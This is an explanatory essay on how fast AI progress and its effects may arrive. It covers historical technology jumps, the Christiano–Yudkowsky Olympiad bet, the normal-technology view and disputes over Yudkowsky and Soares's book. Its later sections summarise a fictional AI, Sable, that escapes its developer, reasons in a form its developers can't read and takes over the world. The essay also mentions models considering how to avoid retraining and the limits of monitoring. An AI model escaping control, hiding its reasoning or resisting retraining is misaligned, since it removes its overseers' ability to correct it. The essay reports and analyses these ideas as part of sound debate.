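Christiano says the basic argument has a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He says he would be fairly convinced of a jump in AI if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in explosives. AI Impacts investigated how common such exceptions are, and Grace (2020) reports the results.

The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps rather than picking technologies at random. According to Discover, they offered the public between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. They examined 38 trends, including ship size, book prices, the strength of explosives and the skill of chess programs.

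| Kind of jump | Events found |
|---|---|
| More than 100 years of progress, clearly off the trend | 10 |
| Between 10 and 100 years, clearly off the trend | 5 |
| At least 10 years, but the earlier trend was unclear | 48 |

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case of a sudden jump. Grace (2015) measures explosive power by how many tree stumps a given amount of explosive could destroy. The amount needed to destroy one stump in the year 800 could destroy a little over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram. But the group found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, as the gun example would lead us to expect. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and early bombs weren't obviously a cheaper way to blow things up.

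The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had also been getting faster gradually. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 could do about 30 miles per hour, a speed that the record-holding liner averaged in 1909. If the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, and by then their speed had been improving for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record.

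Someone watching aeroplanes as well as ships could have seen this coming, but the case is still awkward for the fast-continuous view. An AI might improve steadily at each part of a job but remain unable to do the whole job alone until its weakest skill was good enough, and then all its other improvements would take effect at once. AI Impacts usually answers that people can use a partly capable machine alongside human workers in the meantime, as drivers already do with navigation software. That works only for some skills. A computer that reacts very quickly but can't drive safely is no use to a human driver, because the driver can't use its reactions.

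The steamship *Great Eastern*, of 1858, shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the trend it is compared with. The ship was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size within a couple of decades, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It also lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

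In the study, a typical trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of more than a hundred years' progress, or about 1% per decade. Although rare, jumps of this size accounted for about 14% of all the progress in these trends.

The second figure seems more relevant to AI, because the dispute is mainly about whether AI will pass a particular level, somewhere around human ability, in the middle of a jump. A large jump passes many levels at once, so the chance that one includes any given level is much higher than the chance that one happens in any given year. But the researchers chose trends in which they hoped to find jumps, so 14% is probably too high for technology in general.

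The jumps were also concentrated where Christiano would expect them, in trends that measured features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate, delivered a small payload and wore out its barrels. Leaps in a striking feature are apparently much easier to make than leaps in usefulness. The two trends that involved AI, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more.

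AI Impacts concludes that no argument it has seen justifies expecting a large jump in AI "above the extremely low base rate for all technologies". It still calls the question open, because many people who have studied it disagree. When the group wrote this, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the larger study, Grace said that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. "Extremely low" therefore looks too strong, even allowing for how the researchers chose their cases. The record is a good reason to think a jump in AI is unlikely, but not a reason to ignore the possibility.

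Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change came with a jump. She called this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, people who see a jump in AI progress should expect unusually fast progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

### Which past cases resemble AI

Yudkowsky accepts that inventions have precursors, but he doesn't think they matter much. Very often, he says, the precursor didn't produce the exciting result that persuaded a company's board to invest $100 million. DeepMind's first AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out the shapes of proteins.

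The replacement of horses by cars is another example. One critic of Christiano pointed out that poor cars existed for years with almost no effect on the market for horses, and then good cars destroyed it. Knowing about these precursors would have been little comfort to an investor in horses. Christiano replied that cars replaced horses slowly, and that there were plenty of bad cars well before there were usable ones.

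Whether early versions of an AI technology matter probably depends on whether they are good enough to sell. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that OpenAI's programming assistant Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was still nearly useless, and predicted a series of slightly less bad assistants that would speed up programming a great deal before AI became capable of anything catastrophic. Programming assistants did improve from version to version and became big business along the way, so the early versions mattered in at least this case.

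Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what the Wright brothers' first flight corresponds to in AI, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explained in a later conversation between them. On her account, Yudkowsky compares the first flight to the arrival of AGI, and the earlier history of travel to AI before AGI. Christiano compares the flight to AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012. In his view, the first flight was a weak prototype with little immediate effect on most people's lives, and AI is now going through what aircraft went through in the following decades.

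Christiano thought a small team could make the breakthrough in flight partly because so few others were trying. The first aeroplanes had almost no commercial value, so no large industry was racing to build them. He expected that by the time of AGI, AI companies would be spending so much that their main shortage would be skilled people. Yudkowsky replied that money can't always buy faster progress, since a core research team often doesn't work well with more than about 50 people.

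Yudkowsky doesn't think AI Impacts' historical data has any bearing on the question. He imagined somebody at the dawn of humanity measuring how high various animals could fly, to judge how surprising it would be if a species left the atmosphere. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, made a similar point in a follow-up to Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano. Most shops don't sell books, he argued, but that doesn't matter to a customer who is already in a bookshop. General intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans, so Bensinger thought people should reason from what they know about intelligence and pay little attention to steam engines and telescopes.

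Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave the best reply to this. He argued that if big sudden effects are rare in a great many unrelated fields, there is probably a common cause, even if nobody knows what it is, and without further information he would expect it to apply to AI too. He started from a roughly 5% chance of a sudden jump in AI and was willing to raise it for a good reason. There was such a reason in the case of nuclear weapons, which used entirely new physics. Shah couldn't see anything comparable in AI, and suspected that the real disagreement was about whether general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do.

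Carl Shulman, another researcher in the conversation, argued that a jump would be a "separate, additional miracle", because AI that helps to improve AI hardware and software can produce wildly accelerating progress without one. For a jump to happen too, somebody would have to discover an extraordinary new algorithm, with no weaker predecessor, just as this acceleration began. Shulman thought this unlikely, since single discoveries rarely dominate when thousands or millions of people are contributing.

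This is a strong argument against expecting a jump during an explosion that is already under way. It is weaker if the new algorithm starts the explosion, because then the timing isn't a coincidence. The discovery would still have to be very unusual.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly difficult to find something to bet on. Both predicted the near future mostly by extending current trends, so they expected similar things until shortly before the end. Yudkowsky suggested some events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect the first at all, and expected the second only after humanity had already faced the danger from misaligned AI.

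In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet credibility, not money, on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

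Christiano later wrote more detailed conditions for the 2025 contest on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page of the prediction market Manifold:

- Developers had to finish the AI before 15 July 2025 and could not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check.
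- It had to solve enough problems completely to earn gold, with no partial credit.
- A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.

The deadline caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given about a 10% chance if companies had until then to attempt the 2025 problems.

The difference turned out not to matter. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The Manifold market settled as "yes" with Christiano's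 confirmation, so Yudkowsky won.

The two probabilities determine how much a neutral observer should learn from this. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (16% ÷ 8%)

so the odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster double. Information theorists call a factor of two one bit, and Christiano had promised him "1 bit of epistemic credit". If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 84 ÷ 92 in Yudkowsky's case, or about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour.

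| Confidence in Yudkowsky before | After the gold medal | If there had been no gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |

The result should therefore shift people's views noticeably, but it shouldn't be enough to convince a sceptic. Yudkowsky was less wrong, though both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Christiano added that neither had thought very carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to update less on it.

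The result's implications for the jump view are less clear than its implications for Yudkowsky himself. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. Yet he also wrote that a win might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. These statements don't fit together very well. He explained that a win would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on a slow, smooth process of making models larger.

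The progress that followed doesn't look much like a jump. In 2024, a year before the gold medal, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved Olympiad problems at silver-medal standard, so a slightly worse version did come first. Christiano seems to have been wrong mainly about speed and method. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had been most worried about losing to a traditional theorem prover, and thought a language model was very unlikely to solve the hard combinatorics problems. OpenAI's winner was a language model, and Wei said the company hadn't used a narrow method made for the task.

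One reader of the original bet commented that most people working in deep learning would probably have given a probability even higher than 16%. Someone could therefore have agreed with Christiano about continuity and still made a better forecast than either side of the bet.

### Months or years

More recent versions of the fast-continuous view often predict a shorter transition. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

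The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar forecast in 2025 while criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes his criticism at length. "Sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely," he wrote, and he saw no good argument for expecting them. He expects models to keep improving step by step, but he thinks the world might well go from AI that can automate AI research to true superintelligence in "months or years", and cites work by Davidson and a co-author on how fast such an intelligence explosion could be. He points out that this is still much slower than the days or seconds Yudkowsky considered in 2013.

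MacAskill thinks the crucial period is between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. He expects that developers will then be able to put a huge amount of AI labour into alignment research and will have a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems will be like. In his view, humans first have to align or control a system slightly weaker than AGI. Humans and that system then have to align AGI, and all of them together have to align the next system. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether humans can align a superintelligence.

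MacAskill forecasts a continuous takeoff, but it might not count as slow under Christiano's definition. If AI automates AI research before it has changed much of the rest of the economy, and superintelligence follows within a year, the world economy may not have time to double over four years first. Both men expect continuous progress, but they could still disagree widely about how much time people will have.

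The historical evidence suggests that large breaks are unusual, which supports both MacAskill and Christiano, but it helps MacAskill less. AI Impacts is also sceptical of very fast self-improvement, on the grounds that feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. Anyone who dismisses a jump because of base rates should also be somewhat doubtful that the transition to superintelligence would take only a few months.

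The length of that passage matters a great deal for MacAskill's plan because each step takes time. If developers needed two months to train and test each new system, a two-year passage would give them twelve chances to use one generation to align the next, while a three-month passage would give them only one.

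## The case that AI's effects will stay gradual whatever its abilities

The jump view and the fast-continuous view are mostly about how quickly AI's abilities will grow. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think this speed matters less than both sides assume. They set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

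The word "normal" has caused some confusion. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in this sense, so a normal technology can change almost everything. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also say they don't expect AI progress to hit a wall. Some readers warmed to the normal-technology view after GPT-5 disappointed them, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these readers may have misunderstood it. The view is about AI's effects, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to it.

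### A speed limit at every stage

The argument is based on the study of how inventions spread. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and abilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
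| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Studies of how much it helps users | An able system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. An AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

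Slow adoption can also slow the development of AI methods. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to put cars on real roads to get better data and could only do so as fast as safety allowed. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, takes this to mean that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. This seems right for driving and medicine, but mathematicians didn't have to deploy anything before AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

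Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They concede that instant deployment has removed one source of delay and probably made diffusion slightly faster.

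These figures cover the first few years of a new technology, so although adoption started slowly, they don't show that it will stay slow. The argument about institutions is stronger. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious, and better software wouldn't fix that by itself.

### What remains after AI can do every task

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a chart of the share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude, which Anthropic estimated had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Some readers took the chart as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching.

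Narayanan replied in a short note that people were running several different things together. Someone who delegates a task to an AI may still have to check and correct the result, so delegating a task doesn't mean automating it. Automating every task in a project doesn't automate the project, because somebody still has to choose the tasks and fit the results together. Even a fully automated process might produce more papers without making the field advance any faster. Faster progress, in turn, need not lead to recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. (Yudkowsky's own model allows for the last of these, since it includes a case in which self-improvement fizzles out.)

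Narayanan's main evidence comes from programming. On many teams, AI now writes nearly all the code. These teams still need programmers, they release software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are much better off. A year earlier, many people had expected this change to make software output explode and programmers obsolete. Narayanan acknowledges that AI research may turn out differently, but thinks the same pattern should be the default expectation.

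Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, which he calls the production-progress paradox. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult similar models may end up with similar ideas.

The highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%. Narayanan predicts that even 100% automation of tasks won't cause a discontinuity in most office jobs. People can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify. They will keep the "interstitial tasks", the work in between that is essential but hard to spell out.

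Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on tasks that AI can take over and 10 on interstitial work. If AI finishes its share instantly, the project takes 10 days. That is ten times as fast, and no further improvement at those tasks can speed it up more. If the interstitial work took 50 of the 100 days, the project could go at most twice as fast.

A human bottleneck therefore prevents a runaway, but it may still allow a very large acceleration. Narayanan doesn't estimate how much of AI research is interstitial, which matters more than whether such work exists. His argument also depends on humans continuing to do this work. AI systems might learn to choose projects and combine results, much as they learned to write code, and labeling the remaining work "interstitial" doesn't prevent them from learning to do that too.

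He makes an exception for what he calls full recursive self-improvement, a closed loop with too few points for human oversight. He thinks this could upset the balance of control between people and AI, and that regulators should target it rather than how much computing power a company uses. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because the remaining obstacles lie outside the AI.

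This is a change of emphasis. In 2025 he and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had put measuring progress towards it first on the research agenda for their new research organisation, set out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Evidence about how far AI has already accelerated AI research is mixed. Ramez Naam argued in a September guest post, recounted in Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), that no explosion is imminent, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a marked acceleration.

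Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of change. They place themselves between two groups. The first, which includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The second treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them.

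Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs but clinical trials will still take years. Many sceptics stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether regulators could make trials faster, or whether computer simulations could replace part of them. These are sensible questions, but they show that the limits on speed are partly a matter of choice. If reformers remove the bottlenecks, AI's effects will arrive less gradually.

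### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can already use ChatGPT on their phones without asking anybody.

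The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. "Clinical decisions" covers much more than diagnosis, so the 76% and 12% figures could both be roughly right. Neither figure measures how much better or worse patients fared, which should decide a dispute about AI's effects.

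The group's better argument is that its scenario can happen without most of society adopting AI. The group is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can start using a new one immediately, so slow adoption in hospitals won't delay an intelligence explosion inside those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about how fast AI could change the world.

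Narayanan's point about interstitial work is a partial answer, because it applies inside AI companies too. But it is a claim about what research requires, so statistics on how slowly ordinary people adopt chatbots don't support it.

The two sides also disagree about how long AI needs to learn from experience. If self-driving cars needed two decades of driving, AI might need similarly long periods to learn medicine or economic policy. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from current AI learning inefficiently from data, which could improve. One reader objected that evolution may already have given teenagers most of the skills they need to drive. This objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that AI must always learn slowly.

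Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project disagree less about the shape of progress than their reputations suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to play a gradually larger part in AI development, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agreed, adding that "there are no discontinuities in our model". It expects progress to be continuous but extremely steep, so an argument against a sudden jump does not refute *AI 2027*.

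### Years of technology per year

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks a disagreement about takeoff explains why some people expect human-level AI very soon but aren't worried. Cotra suspects that many of them think AI will still take a very long time to transform the physical world. Some also use "AGI" for a milder kind of AI, which makes the gap between AGI and that transformation look longer.

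She proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. If in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, the speed of takeoff is how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, the fields then make in each calendar year.

- On the fast view, AI first improves itself far beyond human ability within months. It then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries.
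- On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and machines before the feedback loop can get going. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.
- On the third view there is no takeoff. Research speeds up modestly, or AI merely keeps it from slowing down.

Her measure shows why the speed matters. If technology advances two years per calendar year, a country with a six-month lead in AI is one year ahead in weapons. At 400 years per calendar year, the same lead would put it 200 years ahead, and it could probably impose its will on everyone else.

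Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to the third view, but her thought experiment assumes away one of their main arguments. If AI does all the intellectual work, humans have no tasks left to do between the automated ones. The remaining bottlenecks are experiments, factories, trials and laws. How much these slow things down depends on how much of today's research time is spent waiting rather than thinking, which probably varies a great deal between fields. A materials laboratory can save time by testing many samples at once, but a drug trial that follows patients for five years can't be shortened that way.

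### Jumps in ability and jumps in effect

A jump in AI's abilities and a jump in its effects can each happen without the other. A new training method might give a company five years' progress at once, and hospitals might still take ten years to make much use of the improved AI. Steady improvement can also have a sudden effect, as it did when aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic.

On the normal-technology view, AI won't have sudden effects on the world. The view is mostly compatible with sudden gains in ability, though it doesn't predict them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists tests for whether AI has broken with the past, and two of them fit this distinction. One is whether simple scaling models still predict how well AI performs, and the other is whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years. AI's performance could depart from the scaling models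 even while these institutions adapt in that time.

Opponents often miss the difference between what AI can do and how quickly it changes society. If an AI settles a famous mathematical problem, that is weak evidence against a theory about how slowly hospitals change. Nor does slow change in hospitals reveal much about what goes on inside an AI company. A 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, shows that forecasts can be right about the technology and wrong about its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor found his predictions about AI technology up to 2026 eerily accurate, but thought his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and he conceded the point.

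Still, Narayanan and Kapoor can't treat every advance in ability as irrelevant. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it does, that part of their position will be wrong, even if adoption remains slow.

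The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with the sceptics but thinks they should claim less. He considers three predictions: AI will soon take over most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each combines a direction with a speed and a scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments are not decisive, and show at most that the predictions are wrong about speed and scale.

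He adds that sceptics have often done worse at forecasting abilities. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, well below even Christiano's 8%. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI won't be able to do. It is a much weaker reason to distrust sceptics' forecasts about adoption, where their record looks better.

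The direction of AI's effects may matter even if they arrive slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. If AI eventually does most of the work that gives people income and political influence, a thirty-year delay would give them more time to prepare for that change but would not remove the need to.

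Slow adoption also offers limited protection against catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, proponents of the normal-technology view explain that their economic and safety arguments are different, and that many people accept only the first. A hospital that is cautious about adopting AI delays AI's medical benefits, but it doesn't delay a criminal who uses AI to attack the hospital's computers, or an AI that escapes from its developer.

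To keep AI safe, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on spreading defences across society and on controlling AI through audits and monitoring, even if nobody has fully solved alignment. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would work on far more capable AI. How long the controls remain useful therefore depends on how quickly AI's abilities grow, even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.

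## Whether each side misdescribes the other

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that both admirers and critics misread them. Others in the dispute about jumps make the same complaint, and since September 2025 it has mostly concerned Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several critics said that the book's case depends on a sudden jump. Defenders replied that the critics were attacking a claim the book doesn't make, and one defender then had to apologise for attacking a claim that a critic hadn't made.

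"The book depends on a jump" can mean that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a jump, a claim their own words can refute. It can also mean that their conclusion doesn't follow without a jump, whatever they themselves think. A critic who means the second may be mistaken, but isn't misrepresenting what they said. Much of the quarrel came from people hearing one of these claims when somebody had made the other.

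### The book and its story

The book argues, roughly, that developers can't choose what a very capable AI system will end up wanting, because they grow it through training and don't design it in detail. On this view, a superintelligence with goals of its own would pursue them best by taking power and using up the resources that people need to live, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. The book concludes that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die, and that governments should stop the attempt everywhere.

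The book's title leaves out the condition about present methods. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes the authors' own statement of their thesis, which applies to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques".

The middle part of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, has made several technical advances and leaves Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable escapes Galvanic's control and takes over the world in the following months, and becomes vastly superintelligent only after that.

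### Collier and Harms

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025. Collier worries about superintelligent AI too, but she thought Yudkowsky and Soares had based their whole argument on an intelligence explosion without defending it. The main reply is Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). (IABIED is the usual abbreviation of the book's title.) Harms works at MIRI, so he isn't a neutral reader, but he quotes Collier at length, which is useful because she later revised her review.

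| Topic | First version, as Harms quotes it | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| What the case rests on | An intelligence explosion, which is "load-bearing for everything that follows" | Fast takeoff, which is "central" to the belief that extinction is nearly inevitable |
| Why to doubt it | Neural networks have improved continuously | Progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, and AI has spent a long time between village idiot and Einstein |
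| What the authors must think of current AI | So unlike "the thing on the other side of FOOM" that present work is irrelevant | So unlike superintelligence that studying it can't teach us anything |

Harms took a summary of the book by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, and asked which of its points required an intelligence explosion. The first four are that superintelligence is possible, that AI minds are alien and poorly understood, that training can't reliably make them nice, and that nearly any AI will want power. He thought none of these depended on the speed of takeoff. He guessed that Collier had in mind the fifth, that humanity gets only one chance, and replied that gradual progress lets people practice on easier problems but doesn't give them a second chance at the real one.

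Harms also pointed to Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, an AI that can't improve itself much. Nothing like an intelligence explosion happens in the story until Sable already controls the planet. According to Harms, they wrote it that way on purpose, to show that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

Harms conceded that Collier hadn't invented the idea of explosive self-improvement. MIRI has discussed it since the organization was called the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky still thinks it at least somewhat likely. Harms wrote that one of the most useful things he learned from the book was that the core argument works without it. Since Harms works at MIRI and still found this useful to learn, it isn't very surprising that Collier, who knew the older essays, missed it.

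Collier replied in the comments under Harms's post that she had written several drafts that tried to distinguish between FOOM, intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, and had then gone with "the most extreme formulation". She agreed that this wording was not accurate. She kept the weaker claim that the book's scenario makes no sense without "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. She accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares believe their story doesn't need one, but she thinks they are wrong.

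This criticism differs from her original one because it is no longer about what the authors assume. She also explained that she mainly objected to their certainty. She would agree that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but not that every current plan is bound to fail. Harms replied that he didn't think the book proved certainty either. By then their positions were much closer than their opening posts suggest.

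Collier was right to withdraw her first claim in a comment, but her revised review still partly reflects it. The review calls the intelligence explosion "essential" to the next step in MIRI's story, which it says makes up roughly the first two thirds of the book. "Fast takeoff" doesn't describe what happens to Sable much better. Collier defines it as rapid, sharp progress from subhuman to superhuman ability on most or all intellectual tasks, but Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, says Sable stalls at around human level. Of the four terms Collier tried to distinguish, only "discontinuity" could fit Sable's case.

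In both versions, she also plainly misreads Yudkowsky and Soares as expecting the danger to come from a single superintelligent AI. They write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, and in their online supplement they call the number of AIs "a hard call".

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went further than Harms. He wrote that the book "very explicitly does not depend on the foom" and that reading Collier felt like watching somebody argue with a phantom. His claim seems right about the number of AIs but too strong about the intelligence explosion. Collier says that the idea gets two sentences in the introduction, and Bensinger agrees that the book has only a few words on AIs speeding up AI research. A reader who already associates Yudkowsky with FOOM could easily think that the book says so little about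 it because it assumes it.

Harms also misread Collier at one point. She had written that current techniques do "a reasonably good job" of preventing openly hostile behaviour like that of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Harms treated this as a claim that researchers had solved alignment for present language models, and offered her a bet on it. A reader pointed out that she had not said this. Harms agreed, and regretted that his anger had "turned into snark".

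### How sudden Sable is

Collier's best remaining evidence for a discontinuity was the book's story about Sable. In her comments she described Sable as an AI that "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape. One commenter answered that Sable just has more of the same general abilities it had before. Collier replied by quoting the book, "A new sort of mind begins to think", and listing things that Sable does for the first time. It realises that it wants new skills, finds that it can change itself to get them, and develops a way of reasoning that its developers can't read. She attributed all of this to a single technological breakthrough.

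Another commenter checked the list against the book and found several mistakes:

- Sable's wish to change itself isn't new. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether its thoughts are unprecedented and answer "Not really", because AI models had already thought about avoiding retraining in 2024.
- Sable didn't invent reasoning without words. Galvanic's engineers had built it to reason in long strings of numbers.
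- The story has three technical advances, not one. The commenter thought that OpenAI had made changes of about the same size between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when it trained models to use tools, to reason at length, and to learn from data that other AIs had written.

Collier accepted that she should have been more precise about the engineers' role. But she pointed to a later passage in which Sable's thoughts drift, without anyone planning it, into something like a different language. She also noted that Sable, unlike earlier models in the story, could make itself smarter during training. The commenter granted that this ability was new and "in some sense discontinuous" with what earlier systems in the story could do.

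So Collier was wrong about Sable's desires and partly right about its abilities. It is harder to say how large a jump the story contains. Collier thinks it is radical, while Zvi called it very mild. The commenter thought that the story was stranger than perhaps 80% of what current trends would lead one to expect, and that reality would probably be a bit more continuous. Nobody in the exchange offered a trend from which to measure the jump in years.

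Bensinger's account of where the idea came from may explain why they couldn't agree. He says the overnight run was based on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that had just finished a run on a difficult puzzle test called ARC-AGI when the authors were writing that part. He thinks AI regularly advances by steps of that size, which add up to fairly smooth curves. If he is right, Sable could be a large jump on one test and an ordinary new model on a broad index such as the ECI, and Collier and her critics would both have a point about the sixteen-hour run.

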